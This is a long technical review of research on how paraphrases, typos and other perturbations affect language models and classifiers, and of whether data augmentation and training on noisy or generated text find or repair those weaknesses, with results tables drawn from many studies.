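Researchers usually evaluate these checks against human judgement, but that depends on what people are asked to judge. Cho and colleagues give the example of changing "great" to "superb" in a film review. Most readers would say the meaning is the same and the label should stay positive, but a model that gives a numerical score might reasonably raise it. People can also be stricter than an automatic judge. Romanou and colleagues used a language model that found only five spoilt questions in 2,400, but human annotators disagreed with it on 6% of the cases they both judged, so the annotators probably objected more often.

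### Failures without any change

Some failures have nothing to do with the paraphrase. As a control, Cho and colleagues gave the model the same input twice, and 10% of these tests failed, compared with 17% of tests with paraphrased text. The two figures cover different mixes of tasks, so subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing, but much of the apparent sensitivity to paraphrase may have other causes.

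Outputs can vary at random, and comparing them can also introduce errors. Cho and colleagues used a similarity score to decide whether two free-form answers meant the same thing. The score sometimes treated "unknown" and another phrase with the same meaning as different answers. Such mistakes caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering.

Rerunning failed tests helps separate consistent failures from chance ones. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests nine times. Counting the original run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, which they take as evidence that randomness is not a major concern. The other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single run is still weak evidence about an individual input.

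A failure that recurs in every run can also be a false alarm. In the hand-checked sample, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures. This makes sense because a paraphrase that changes the right answer will keep producing a different output however often the tester runs it.

### Unstable models or unstable marking?

Researchers have reported that small changes to the instructions in a prompt can greatly change a model's benchmark score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from the way researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, keeping the questions the same but using 12 versions of the instructions for each benchmark. The versions differed in wording and in details such as whether the answer options had letters or numbers.

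Evaluations often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options, ignoring what it writes, or by searching its output for an answer in a fixed format. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it gives the right answer in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each written response with the correct answer.

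On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each version of the instructions and calculated the average correlation between rankings, where 1 means that the order never changed:

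| Benchmark | Scored by option probabilities | Scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the MATH benchmark, a conventional program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the language-model judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

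This is good evidence that careless scoring can make a model appear sensitive, but it does not show that the model's answers are stable. In a check on the judge, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 versions. The model was right under some versions and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues emphasise the other 73% and conclude that the instructions have minimal effect on correctness.

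A question counts toward the 27% if just one of its 12 answers differs from the rest, so the chance that any single rewording changes the verdict is lower than 27%. But rigid scoring can't explain these changes, because people marked the answers.

### Rewording the questions themselves

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how unstable individual answers are when the questions are reworded and the instructions stay the same. They tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, including GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then checked the rest with both a language-model judge and an entailment test in each direction. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged that the two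 questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. Because that average can hide changes on individual questions, Faghih and colleagues also compared the verdict on each original question with the most common verdict across all its wordings. The two differed for up to 23% of questions. In up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, the verdicts differed within the set.

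Average accuracy can hide how much rewording changes a model's results. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using the most common verdict across a question's rewordings instead of the verdict on the original wording raised accuracy by only half a point. But the verdict changed for 16.5% of questions, and 30.8% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting verdicts.

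Part of the conflict may come from the few paraphrases that changed the meaning but passed the checks. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has five, about 18% of the sets will contain at least one bad paraphrase, since 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18. Not all of these bad paraphrases would change the answer. The most common verdict in each set is a safer measure, because one bad paraphrase can rarely change it.

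The verdicts also include "not attempted", so a change is not always between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-3.5's verdict changed for 21.8% of questions. It got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by the most common verdict, so changes involving a correct answer can account for at most 15.9% of questions. In the remaining changes, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer. That may still matter to a user, but it's a different problem from losing a correct answer.

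Faghih and colleagues calculate two further accuracies, one that counts a question as correct if the model gets at least one wording right and another that requires it to get every wording right. They treat the first as an estimate of what the model knows and the second as an estimate of what it knows reliably. The gap between them depends partly on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 50% chance of answering each of five wordings correctly would get at least one right 97% of the time and all five right 3% of the time, without knowing the answer in any useful sense.

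Question length and complexity alone don't seem to explain the failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which describes a paraphrase generator built to expose inconsistent factual answers, compares paraphrases that made a small Qwen model fail with others that did not. The two groups largely overlapped in length and grammatical complexity, so a tester could not use either to predict which rewordings would make the model fail.

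Some results for newer models look more stable, but they are only overall failure rates. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse stored information about users, includes a check on 50 paraphrased cases. After paraphrasing, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate for bringing up information in an unrelated context went from 36% to 34%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%. On a test of excessive agreement with the user, GPT-5.2 failed 52% of the cases both before and after paraphrasing, but these could be the same 26 cases or largely different ones.

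## What does unguided data augmentation do, and does it find weaknesses?

A reworded sentence can be used as a test or added to the training set as a new example with the original's label. Adding such examples can raise a model's accuracy considerably, especially when real examples are scarce, but it doesn't by itself identify what the model gets wrong.

### Random edits and back-translation

Easy data augmentation (EDA) is one of the simplest techniques. A program takes a training sentence, replaces some words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes others at random. The altered sentence keeps the original's label. Back-translation, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to produce paraphrases, translates a sentence into another language and back.

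Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested both techniques on six datasets. The better of the two raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 1.13 percentage points with 500 training examples and 0.61 points with the full training sets. RoBERTa's accuracy changed by −0.14 and +0.03 points, respectively. These figures may overstate the benefit of augmentation, because the researchers made twice as many attempts to find good training settings across the two techniques as they did for the unaugmented models.

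RoBERTa had learned from much more text than BERT before this training began. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it had already seen the variety of wording that augmentation would have added.

The researchers also came close to using augmentation to find a weakness. They read film reviews that an LSTM, an older kind of network, classified correctly only after augmentation and RoBERTa classified correctly without it. Many of the reviews had odd words or sentence structures. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for a random hundred. The unaugmented LSTM probably had trouble with unusual vocabulary.

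But the researchers, not the augmentation program, found those reviews. They compared trained models on labelled reviews and read the ones where the results differed. Two LSTMs trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some reviews, quite possibly the unusual ones, so augmentation may not account for every change.

### New examples from GPT-3

Ribeiro and Lundberg cited *GPT3Mix* as an example of unguided augmentation. In it, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to blend existing examples into new ones. For film reviews, the procedure is:

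1. A program draws two labelled reviews at random from the training set.
2. It puts them in a prompt with a short description of the task.
3. GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a new review and then a label for it.
4. The program records how probable GPT-3 considered each possible label.
5. A smaller model, such as BERT, trains on the real and generated reviews together.

If *P(y)* is the probability that GPT-3 gives to the label *y* after the new text, the label used in training is

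*q(y) = P(y) / (the sum of P over all possible labels)*

This is a soft label, which divides the probability among the options instead of choosing one. For example, given "Laughably, irredeemably awful." (negative) and "Well-made but mush-hearted." (positive), GPT-3 produced "Groundbreaking, disturbing." with a soft label of 75% positive and 25% negative.

Yoo and colleagues kept only a small part of the training data for seven classification tasks and generated ten new examples for every real one. BERT's average accuracy was:

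| Share of training data kept | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation | GPT3Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 56.4% | 69.2% |
| 0.3% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| 1% | 75.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% | 79.2% |

GPT-3 might have seen some of these datasets during training. To check, the researchers collected film reviews posted after GPT-3's training data ended. With 1% of those, GPT3Mix raised BERT's accuracy from 57.9% to 75.4%, so memorised reviews can't explain the gain.

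Augmentation sometimes lowered accuracy, which the averages don't show. On TREC6, where the task is to sort questions by the type of answer they need, GPT3Mix raised accuracy from 32.1% to 47.7% with 0.1% of the data but lowered it from 67.0% to 60.5% with 1%. Flawed synthetic examples may help when there are almost no real ones but do harm once there are enough real ones to learn from.

On CoLA, where the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, augmentation lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 68.5% with 1% of the data. Accuracy after augmentation was almost the same with 0.1% and 0.3% of the data, at 68.6% and 68.7%, and barely varied between runs. We would expect this if BERT had learned to call nearly every sentence grammatical. In that case, augmentation would have created a weakness that isn't visible in the accuracy figure.

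### How much of the gain comes from the new text?

Yoo and colleagues also compared soft labels with ordinary ones on SST-2, a set of film reviews, using a smaller version of GPT-3 and DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT:

| Share of training data kept | No augmentation | New text, one label each | New text, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55.8% | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| 0.3% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
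| 1% | 77.9% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

With ordinary labels, the new text brought only 17% to 38% of the full gain. The rest came from training the smaller model to reproduce GPT-3's graded labels, a technique called knowledge distillation. A large gain is therefore evidence that GPT-3's labels contained useful information that the smaller model had not learned, but it doesn't show what that information was.

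The generated text still depends partly on how a person describes the task in the prompt. When the prompt described the task only as "text" and "label", accuracy on SST-2 with 0.1% of the data was 60.1% instead of 71.2%. Yoo and colleagues wrote several descriptions for each task and kept the one that gave the best results on held-out data. Although they chose what kind of text GPT-3 should write, the method still counts as unguided because they didn't choose what kind of mistake to look for.

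### Labelling existing text

The other work that Ribeiro and Lundberg cite, *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), uses GPT-3 to label existing texts rather than generate new ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few labelled examples followed by a real, unlabelled text, and GPT-3 supplied the label. They then trained smaller models on the results.

GPT-3's labels were attractive because they were cheap. If a text has *t* tokens and the prompt contains *n* labelled examples of similar length, the cost per label in dollars at 2021 prices was

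*0.00004 · t · (n + 1)*

For SST-2, with an average of 19.3 tokens per text and two examples in the prompt, a GPT-3 label costs about $0.0023, compared with an estimated $0.11 for a human label. RoBERTa did as well with $1.10 worth of GPT-3 labels as with $27.50 worth of human labels, a saving of 96%. Across nine tasks, including summarising articles and writing questions, the savings ranged from 50% to 96%.

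These savings apply to small budgets. With enough money, human labels gave better results because they were more accurate. The human labels came with the datasets, so their cost is an estimate, and real projects often pay several people to label the same text.

Labelling existing text supplies the expected answers for a test, which usually take a lot of work to produce. A tester could run the target model on the same texts and look for disagreements with GPT-3. But this can't reveal how the model handles kinds of text that nobody has collected.

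Suppose that GPT-3 and the target model each label 90% of reviews correctly, that their mistakes are independent and that there are only two labels. They will disagree on 18% of the reviews, and GPT-3 will be wrong in half of those cases. Both will be wrong on another 1%, which the comparison will miss. Real language models probably share more mistakes than this, which would leave more errors undetected.

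Wang, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3's labels were more often right when it assigned them a high probability, so they replaced the least certain labels with human ones. A tester could also rank disagreements by label probability to decide which to check first.

### Training sets made of generated text

*Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses no human labels. GPT3Mix starts from labelled examples and has the language model write a text before its label, whereas the zero-label method specifies the label first. A program gives a language model up to 32 real but unlabelled reviews and a description of the desired label, such as a positive review, and the model writes a text to match.

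The researchers generated 10,000 texts per label for sentiment tasks and trained a large version of BERT on them. Its accuracy on IMDb film reviews was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for the same model trained on human labels. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy was 87.6% with the generated texts and 87.8% with human labels. The training method can also learn from real unlabelled text, which may account for part of the result. Real text was also important in the prompts, as accuracy on IMDb was 64.2% without any sample reviews.

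Some generated texts didn't match their labels, so the researchers added a filter that removes an example during training if the classifier confidently predicts a different label. The filter raised accuracy from 96.5% to 99.2% on DBpedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic.

Removing those disagreements made the classifier better, so many of them were probably labelling errors. A tester who used the unfiltered texts would treat them as possible failures of the classifier and risk many false alarms.

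### When do language models beat older techniques?

Newer comparisons agree that language models help most when there are very few real examples. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) trained classifiers 267,300 times on six datasets to compare paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with older techniques. The best older technique used BERT to insert plausible words into a sentence.

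The difference between paraphrases and inserted words was usually not statistically significant. With 5 to 20 real examples per label, paraphrases tended to do better, by 2% to 11% in relative terms when the researchers trained all of a classifier's parameters. With 30 or more, the advantage shrank to between 0.5% and 4%. A batch of paraphrases cost about $5, and a batch of the same size with inserted words cost about $0.30.

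*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared 11 augmentation techniques on seven datasets, some of which had many more examples of one label than another. Each training set had 5,000 real examples, and each technique added about 5,000 more. The score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a label's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that label that are right. Macro F1 averages this over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

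| Task | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation | EmbSMOTE | Language-model paraphrases | LLM2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.868 |
| Question types, 6 labels | 0.903 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| Emotions, 13 labels | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.557 | 0.524 |
| Emotions, 28 labels | 0.182 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.292 | 0.237 | 0.203 |

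EmbSMOTE represents each training text as a list of numbers, picks a point between two texts with the same label and adds a copy of the real training text nearest to that point. It generates no new text, but it did best on both emotion tasks. Inoshita concludes that language-model techniques are at best equal to it. In two of the paper's significance tests, a language-model technique did significantly better than EmbSMOTE, but both differences are tiny.

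*Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), an earlier comparison on emotion data, suggests something similar. According to Inoshita's summary, back-translation and paraphrasing can work at least as well as asking a language model to write new texts without giving it examples.

The language models in Inoshita's study were small, with 8 billion parameters, and a better generator may narrow the gap. One of the techniques came from *CIEGAD* (2025), a framework that groups similar texts under each label and prompts a language model to write new ones within or beyond those groups. When Inoshita replaced Llama 3.1 with the newer Qwen3, this technique's score on the 28 emotions rose from 0.229 to 0.281, statistically indistinguishable from EmbSMOTE's. It also scored slightly higher than EmbSMOTE on the 13 emotions with only 500 or 1,000 real examples, though by less than the usual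 variation between runs.

### How varied is the generated text?

A program can produce thousands of nearly identical examples. About 80% of the back-translations in Cegin and colleagues' study were duplicates. Longpre and colleagues had earlier reduced this problem by choosing the most altered of six translations.

Text generated by language models can also be repetitive in less obvious ways. When Inoshita gave Llama 3.1 only a label and asked for a matching text, the results formed one or two tight clusters that lay apart from the real data. The generated texts were also two to four times as long as real ones on average. Paraphrasing lengthened short texts and shortened long ones.

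This repetition did not necessarily make the examples bad for training. Only 58% to 61% of the texts that EmbSMOTE added were distinct, and the share of distinct texts had almost no correlation with the classifier's score. A broader vocabulary correlated with higher scores (0.51), but may not have caused them.

Tests need more variety than training data does. A second copy of a training example can help a model learn but is nearly useless as a test. A hundred variations on one generated review could make a single fault look like a hundred. Text unlike the training data might expose failures that familiar text would not, provided that users would plausibly write it.

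### Reading a weakness from a higher score

If adding unguided examples raises the score, we can infer only that the model could benefit from more training data of that kind, and even that may be wrong.

On the 28 emotions, EmbSMOTE raised macro F1 from 0.182 to 0.292 without adding any new text. Part of the gain may have come from longer training. Inoshita trained every model for three passes through its training set, and augmentation roughly doubled that set, so the augmented models processed about twice as many examples. A fairer baseline would have trained for six passes through the original examples.

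Augmentation can also leave a serious weakness in place without pointing to it. EDA, back-translation and EmbSMOTE all left the F1 score at zero for six rare emotions, including grief, pride and relief. Some rare emotions had as few as three training examples. The rising average hid these failures. The scores for individual labels showed them, and those scores came from the ordinary labelled test set rather than the generated text.

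LLM2LLM is guided, because a language model writes new examples similar to those that a small classifier gets wrong. Yet it brought the smallest gain of any technique in the table on both emotion tasks. A technique's score gain is therefore a poor measure of how well it locates weaknesses.

### Turning generated examples into tests

To use a generated example as a test, a tester needs a reliable expected answer and must run the target model on the example before training the model on it. If the model labels "Groundbreaking, disturbing." negative, that may be a mistake or a reasonable reading of an ambiguous review. GPT-3 gave the negative label a 25% probability. Keeping only texts for which GPT-3 gives one label a probability near 100% should reduce false alarms, but many of those texts would probably be too easy to make the target model fail.

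Another option is to calculate the answer from an equation, as in *MGSM-Pro*. This works only for tasks where an equation gives the answer, and people still have to prepare the templates.

For other tasks, a person can check only the cases where the model disagrees with the expected label. If that happens on 60 of 1,000 generated reviews, they read 60 reviews instead of 1,000. They also need to work out what the real failures have in common, because a list of misclassified reviews doesn't identify a weakness by itself.

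Even a well-checked set of generated inputs may contain little that the seed inputs lack. Yoo and colleagues observed that the reviews GPT-3 generated followed the sentiment and sentence structure of the two reviews in the prompt. If the seed inputs contain no double negatives, the generated ones will probably contain few.

These augmentation studies measure how much a classifier improves, but none reports how many failures the generated texts exposed that the existing test set missed. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model on both sets before retraining, remove false alarms, and count the kinds of failure that appear only in the generated set.

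## Does training on perturbed or generated text remove the weaknesses?

A perturbation program can produce training text as easily as tests, so the same tool could in principle find a weakness and repair it. But a model may learn to handle the exact errors in its training text and still fail on others.

### One kind of noise at a time

Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN, the translation system that represents words by their letters, on misspelt text. They put errors into the foreign half of the training data and left the English translations alone. The noisy text replaced the clean text, so each new system had as many training sentences as the original. For mixtures, they chose one kind of noise at random for each sentence. The BLEU scores for German were:

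| Training text | Tested on clean text | Swap | Fully Random | Keyboard Typo | Natural noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Fully Random | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard Typo | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural noise | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Fully Random and Keyboard Typo | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
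| Fully Random, Keyboard Typo and natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on keyboard typos restored nearly all the performance lost to them but did not help with the errors people really make. A developer who tested the retrained system with the same typo generator would wrongly conclude that it could cope with misspellings. Training on fully scrambled words even made the weakness to keyboard typos worse, cutting the score on them by more than half. The benefit of training carried over only from harder kinds of scrambling to easier ones. For example, the system trained on fully scrambled words could handle single swaps.

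The system trained on natural noise scored 34.59 on misspelt text but only 25.79 on clean text. The noise came from a lookup table that had misspellings for just 1,344 German words, about 2.5 for each, and the program replaced those words wherever they appeared. It made roughly 1.5 million replacements in the training text, so the average misspelling appeared more than 400 times. The misspellings in the test text came from the same table, as Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge. The 34.59 is therefore good evidence that the system learned a list of known misspellings, but weak evidence that it could cope with new ones. The score on clean text was probably low because the training text contained almost none of the correct spellings of those words.

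Training on the mixture of three noises gave the best average over all six test sets (the five in the table and Middle Random), at 30.70, but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. Variety alone did not make the system tolerant of unfamiliar errors. When the mixture left out natural errors, the system scored only 15.59 on them.

Mixing also failed with Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar, a system that represents a word by the average of its letters and so treats a scrambled word exactly like the original. After training on the same three noises, its score on clean French text fell from 34.26 to 3.10.

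### A milder mixture with missing letters

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using the same three languages. They put only synthetic errors into the training text and tested the system on natural ones. Each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four errors: losing a letter, gaining a letter, having a letter replaced at random, or having two neighbouring letters swapped. They generated new errors on every pass through the training data.

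| Language | Share of test words misspelt | BLEU after clean training | BLEU after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

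Training on noisy text mainly helps with text that contains far more errors than people usually make. At the highest error rates, it regained 50% of the lost BLEU in German, 28% in French and about 20% in Czech. At the lowest rates, which are close to the 2.18% that Peters and Martins estimated for English Reddit posts, it gained 1.15 points in French and almost nothing in the other two languages. It hardly affected results on clean text.

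Results on real social media text are consistent with this. On MTNT, a set of Reddit posts with translations, noisy training moved the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 and the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1, neither a significant change. The posts differ from ordinary text mainly in their new words, foreign terms, grammar and emoticons, and Karpukhin and colleagues point out that misspellings are not especially common in them. Many of the unusual spellings are abbreviations, such as *catho* for *catholique*, which don't resemble random letter errors.

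To find out which errors were useful in training, they tried each type alone and then removed each from the full mixture. The changes in BLEU on heavily misspelt German were:

| Error in training text | Used alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Missing letter | +4.90 | −8.38 |
| Extra letter | +2.51 | −4.53 |
| Wrong letter | −0.50 | −3.11 |
| Swapped letters | +1.55 | −0.27 |

This explains much of the disagreement with Belinkov and Bisk, whose synthetic noise had no missing or extra letters, though missing letters were common among the natural German errors. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that missing and extra letters help because they change the distances between the other letters, which forces the system to rely less on exact positions.

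The two studies also differ in other ways. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words clean, kept generating new errors during training and used a newer type of network. But when they kept that setup and left only missing-letter errors out of the training noise, the score on natural errors fell to 14.96, not far above the 12.49 without any training noise. So the choice of errors matters, and choosing well requires knowing what errors people make.

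### Which perturbations respond to training?

Training removes sensitivity to some perturbations more easily than others. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, tested whether this depends on how easily a model learns to recognise the perturbation. They gave each text a random label, 0 or 1, and perturbed some of the texts labelled 1, so that the perturbation was the only clue to the label. After training a model on these texts, they calculated

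*learnability = accuracy on perturbed test texts − accuracy on the same texts unperturbed*

They then returned to the real labels, added perturbed copies of the training examples and measured how much accuracy improved on perturbed test texts. The experiment covered four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and eight perturbations. Learnability and improvement had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 on each of three datasets. On average, the easiest perturbation to recognise in film reviews was replacing letters with digits, as in "qui3t", and the hardest was adding or removing spaces.

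Before the extra training, models also tended to lose the most accuracy to the perturbations they could recognise easily. This may explain part of the correlation, since a perturbation that lowers accuracy by one point leaves little to regain. Zhang and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of it, but acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between learnability and robustness. They tested each model on the same perturbation it had trained on, so their results don't show whether a repair carries over to other errors. They also did not examine the effect on clean text.

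### Language models trained on noisy prompts

More recent experiments on larger language models have found modest gains. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, worked with code-writing models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained them on programming requests with typos, changed words or rewritten sentences. If *P* is the share of tasks for which a model writes a working program, their measure of damage is

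*relative degradation = (P_clean − P_perturbed) / P_clean*

Training on perturbed requests usually lowered this by around 4% to 6%. It also usually lowered *P* on clean requests by 1% to 3%, compared with training on clean requests.

Relative degradation can fall even if the model gets no better at perturbed requests, because it also falls when the model gets worse at clean ones. Suppose a model solves 40% of clean tasks and 34% of perturbed ones, a relative degradation of 15%. If training lowers the clean score to 38% and the degradation to 10%, the model now solves 34.2% of perturbed tasks, almost the same as before. The starting scores are invented, but the changes are typical of those Liu and colleagues report, if their percentages are percentage points. When they trained a model on a single perturbation, they also tested it only on perturbations of the same level, so we don't know whether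 training on typos helps with synonyms.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained four Qwen and Llama models on about 123,000 instruction-following examples. In one version of the training data, a program had perturbed every instruction by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. They tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of general academic knowledge, with similarly perturbed instructions. Models trained on the perturbed instructions scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher in accuracy than those trained on clean ones.

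Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gained the most, going from 71.4% to 72.8% accuracy with perturbed instructions. Its accuracy with clean instructions also rose, from 78.1% to 78.6%, so the gap narrowed only from 6.7 points to 5.8. Training cannot close the whole gap, because some perturbations make the question unanswerable. In an example from another benchmark, the program replaced "correct" with "following" in a question about which sentence has the correct adjective order.

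In another experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the shuffled instructions did about as well on ordinary benchmarks as one trained on the originals, and slightly better on some. The researchers suggest that a model can often infer the task from the rest of the input. If so, part of the robustness may come from relying less on the instruction, which would be a disadvantage when the exact wording matters.

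*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that ordinary instruction training raises models' scores but doesn't seem to make them much less sensitive to typos. Increasing model size helped more, at least within some model families. At a typo rate of 10%, small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and large ones lost 3.7%.

### Reasoning instead of retraining

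Lee and Lee, who found that the larger of two Korean models was no more robust than the smaller, tried repairs that leave the model unchanged. They warned the model that the question might contain typos, ran the question through a Korean grammar corrector, or asked the model to reason before answering. For questions with jamo (the letters within a Korean syllable) in the wrong order, average accuracy was:

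| Method | EXAONE 2.4B | EXAONE 7.8B | A.X Light | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 38.4% | 41.4% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Warning | 38.6% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 45.3% |
| Grammar corrector | 37.7% | 41.9% | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| Reasoning | 41.1% | 44.8% | 52.1% | 47.5% |
| *Clean questions, no repair* | 41.9% | 47.2% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| *Clean questions, reasoning* | 45.2% | 49.7% | 57.1% | 53.7% |

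The warning made little difference, and the corrector did more harm than good for three of the four models. It left some errors in place and rewrote badly damaged questions into fluent ones with a different meaning. In one case, it dropped the word "accounting" from a question about accounting information.

Reasoning raised every score, but it helped three of the models more on clean questions than on misspelt ones. For A.X Light, the gap between the two scores grew from 3.3 points to 5.0. Romanou and colleagues similarly found that reasoning barely narrowed the gap for Claude.

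Because reasoning is slow, Lee and Lee also tried using it only when a classifier detected typos from the model's internal states. This shortened the output by about 37% on average and kept much of the gain on misspelt questions. With this method, A.X Light scored higher on questions with jamo in the wrong order (51.0%) than on clean questions (49.6%) because the errors triggered the reasoning, so comparing the two scores would misleadingly suggest that typos help.

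A fairer check used only the 7,311 questions that all four models answered correctly when the text had no errors, so any gain had to come from recovering lost answers. Choosing questions with the classifier beat choosing the same number at random by up to 2.3 points at the highest error rate, but made almost no difference at the lowest. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so customers who use a model through a company's online service can't apply it.

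### Repairs that add new faults

Misspelt training examples are easy to make because they keep their original labels. To fix how a classifier handles meaning, a developer needs new examples with reliable labels. If those examples cover only a narrow range, the model can learn a new shortcut from them.

Ribeiro and Lundberg trained RoBERTa to decide whether two questions mean the same thing and ran it on a CheckList test suite. It failed 22 of 53 topics, getting more than 20% of the tests wrong in each. They chose six topics with high failure rates and tried two ways of fixing the model's errors on them. In one, they trained the model on 50 examples per topic from CheckList's templates. In the other, a user started AdaTest with five examples per topic, then repeatedly retrained the model on the failures found so far and searched for new ones until they became hard to find. This took about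 three rounds and produced about 42 examples per topic. Ribeiro and Lundberg did the same for a sentiment model.

| Accuracy on | Before repair | Template examples | Repeated rounds with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs, ordinary test set | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary test set | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| DynaSent, a harder sentiment test | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

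PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The template examples lowered accuracy on it by 11.5 points, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by less than one point. A developer who checked only the ordinary test set would have missed most of the damage. The repeated rounds worked much better, but their accuracy of 53.8% is still only slightly better than random guessing.

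One of the templates shows how a repair can go wrong. It produced pairs such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", which the model should label as duplicates. It also included pairs that began with "less", to stop the model from relying on word order. After training, the model also labelled questions about becoming "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. It had apparently learned the form of the questions but not that the two adjectives must be opposites.

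AdaTest's examples were more varied than the templates, which may explain part of its advantage. But models trained only on examples from its first round tended to start failing on other topics, so testing again after each repair also seems to matter.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also tried training on question pairs from Polyjuice, a program that edits a sentence slightly, in ways that may change its label. People had labelled thousands of these pairs, compared with about 250 for AdaTest. Training on the Polyjuice pairs fixed two topics, broke one and lowered accuracy on PAWS to 37.8%, while AdaTest fixed 11 topics and broke none.

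Another comparison involved a team at a software company whose classifier looked for tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find faults and GPT-3 to write examples that would fix them. One member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest. On two new datasets, the F1 scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Training data | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
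|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest examples | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The GPT-3 examples achieved a little over half of AdaTest's gain, so writing examples without repeated testing still helped considerably. The comparison somewhat favours AdaTest, because the person using it already knew about the model's faults from the earlier work. Repairs made with AdaTest also introduced new faults. After training to recognise "the experiment will be run next week" as a task, the model wrongly marked "the event will be attended by the dean" as one. The next round of testing exposed this, and further training fixed it.

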